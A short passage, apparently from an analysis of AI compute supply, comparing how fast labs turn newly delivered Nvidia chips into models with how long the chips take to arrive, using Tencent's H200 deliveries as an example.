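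Once new chips are delivered, the best labs would probably turn them into models faster than in 2023. They can improve existing models almost immediately, and nine to thirteen months for a new one is shorter than most of the H800 lags. But getting the chips delivered would probably take longer. In 2023 Nvidia had to make and ship hundreds of thousands of chips for customers. Three years later, 600,000 finished H200s were within an hour's drive of Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, and Tencent had received about 10,000.
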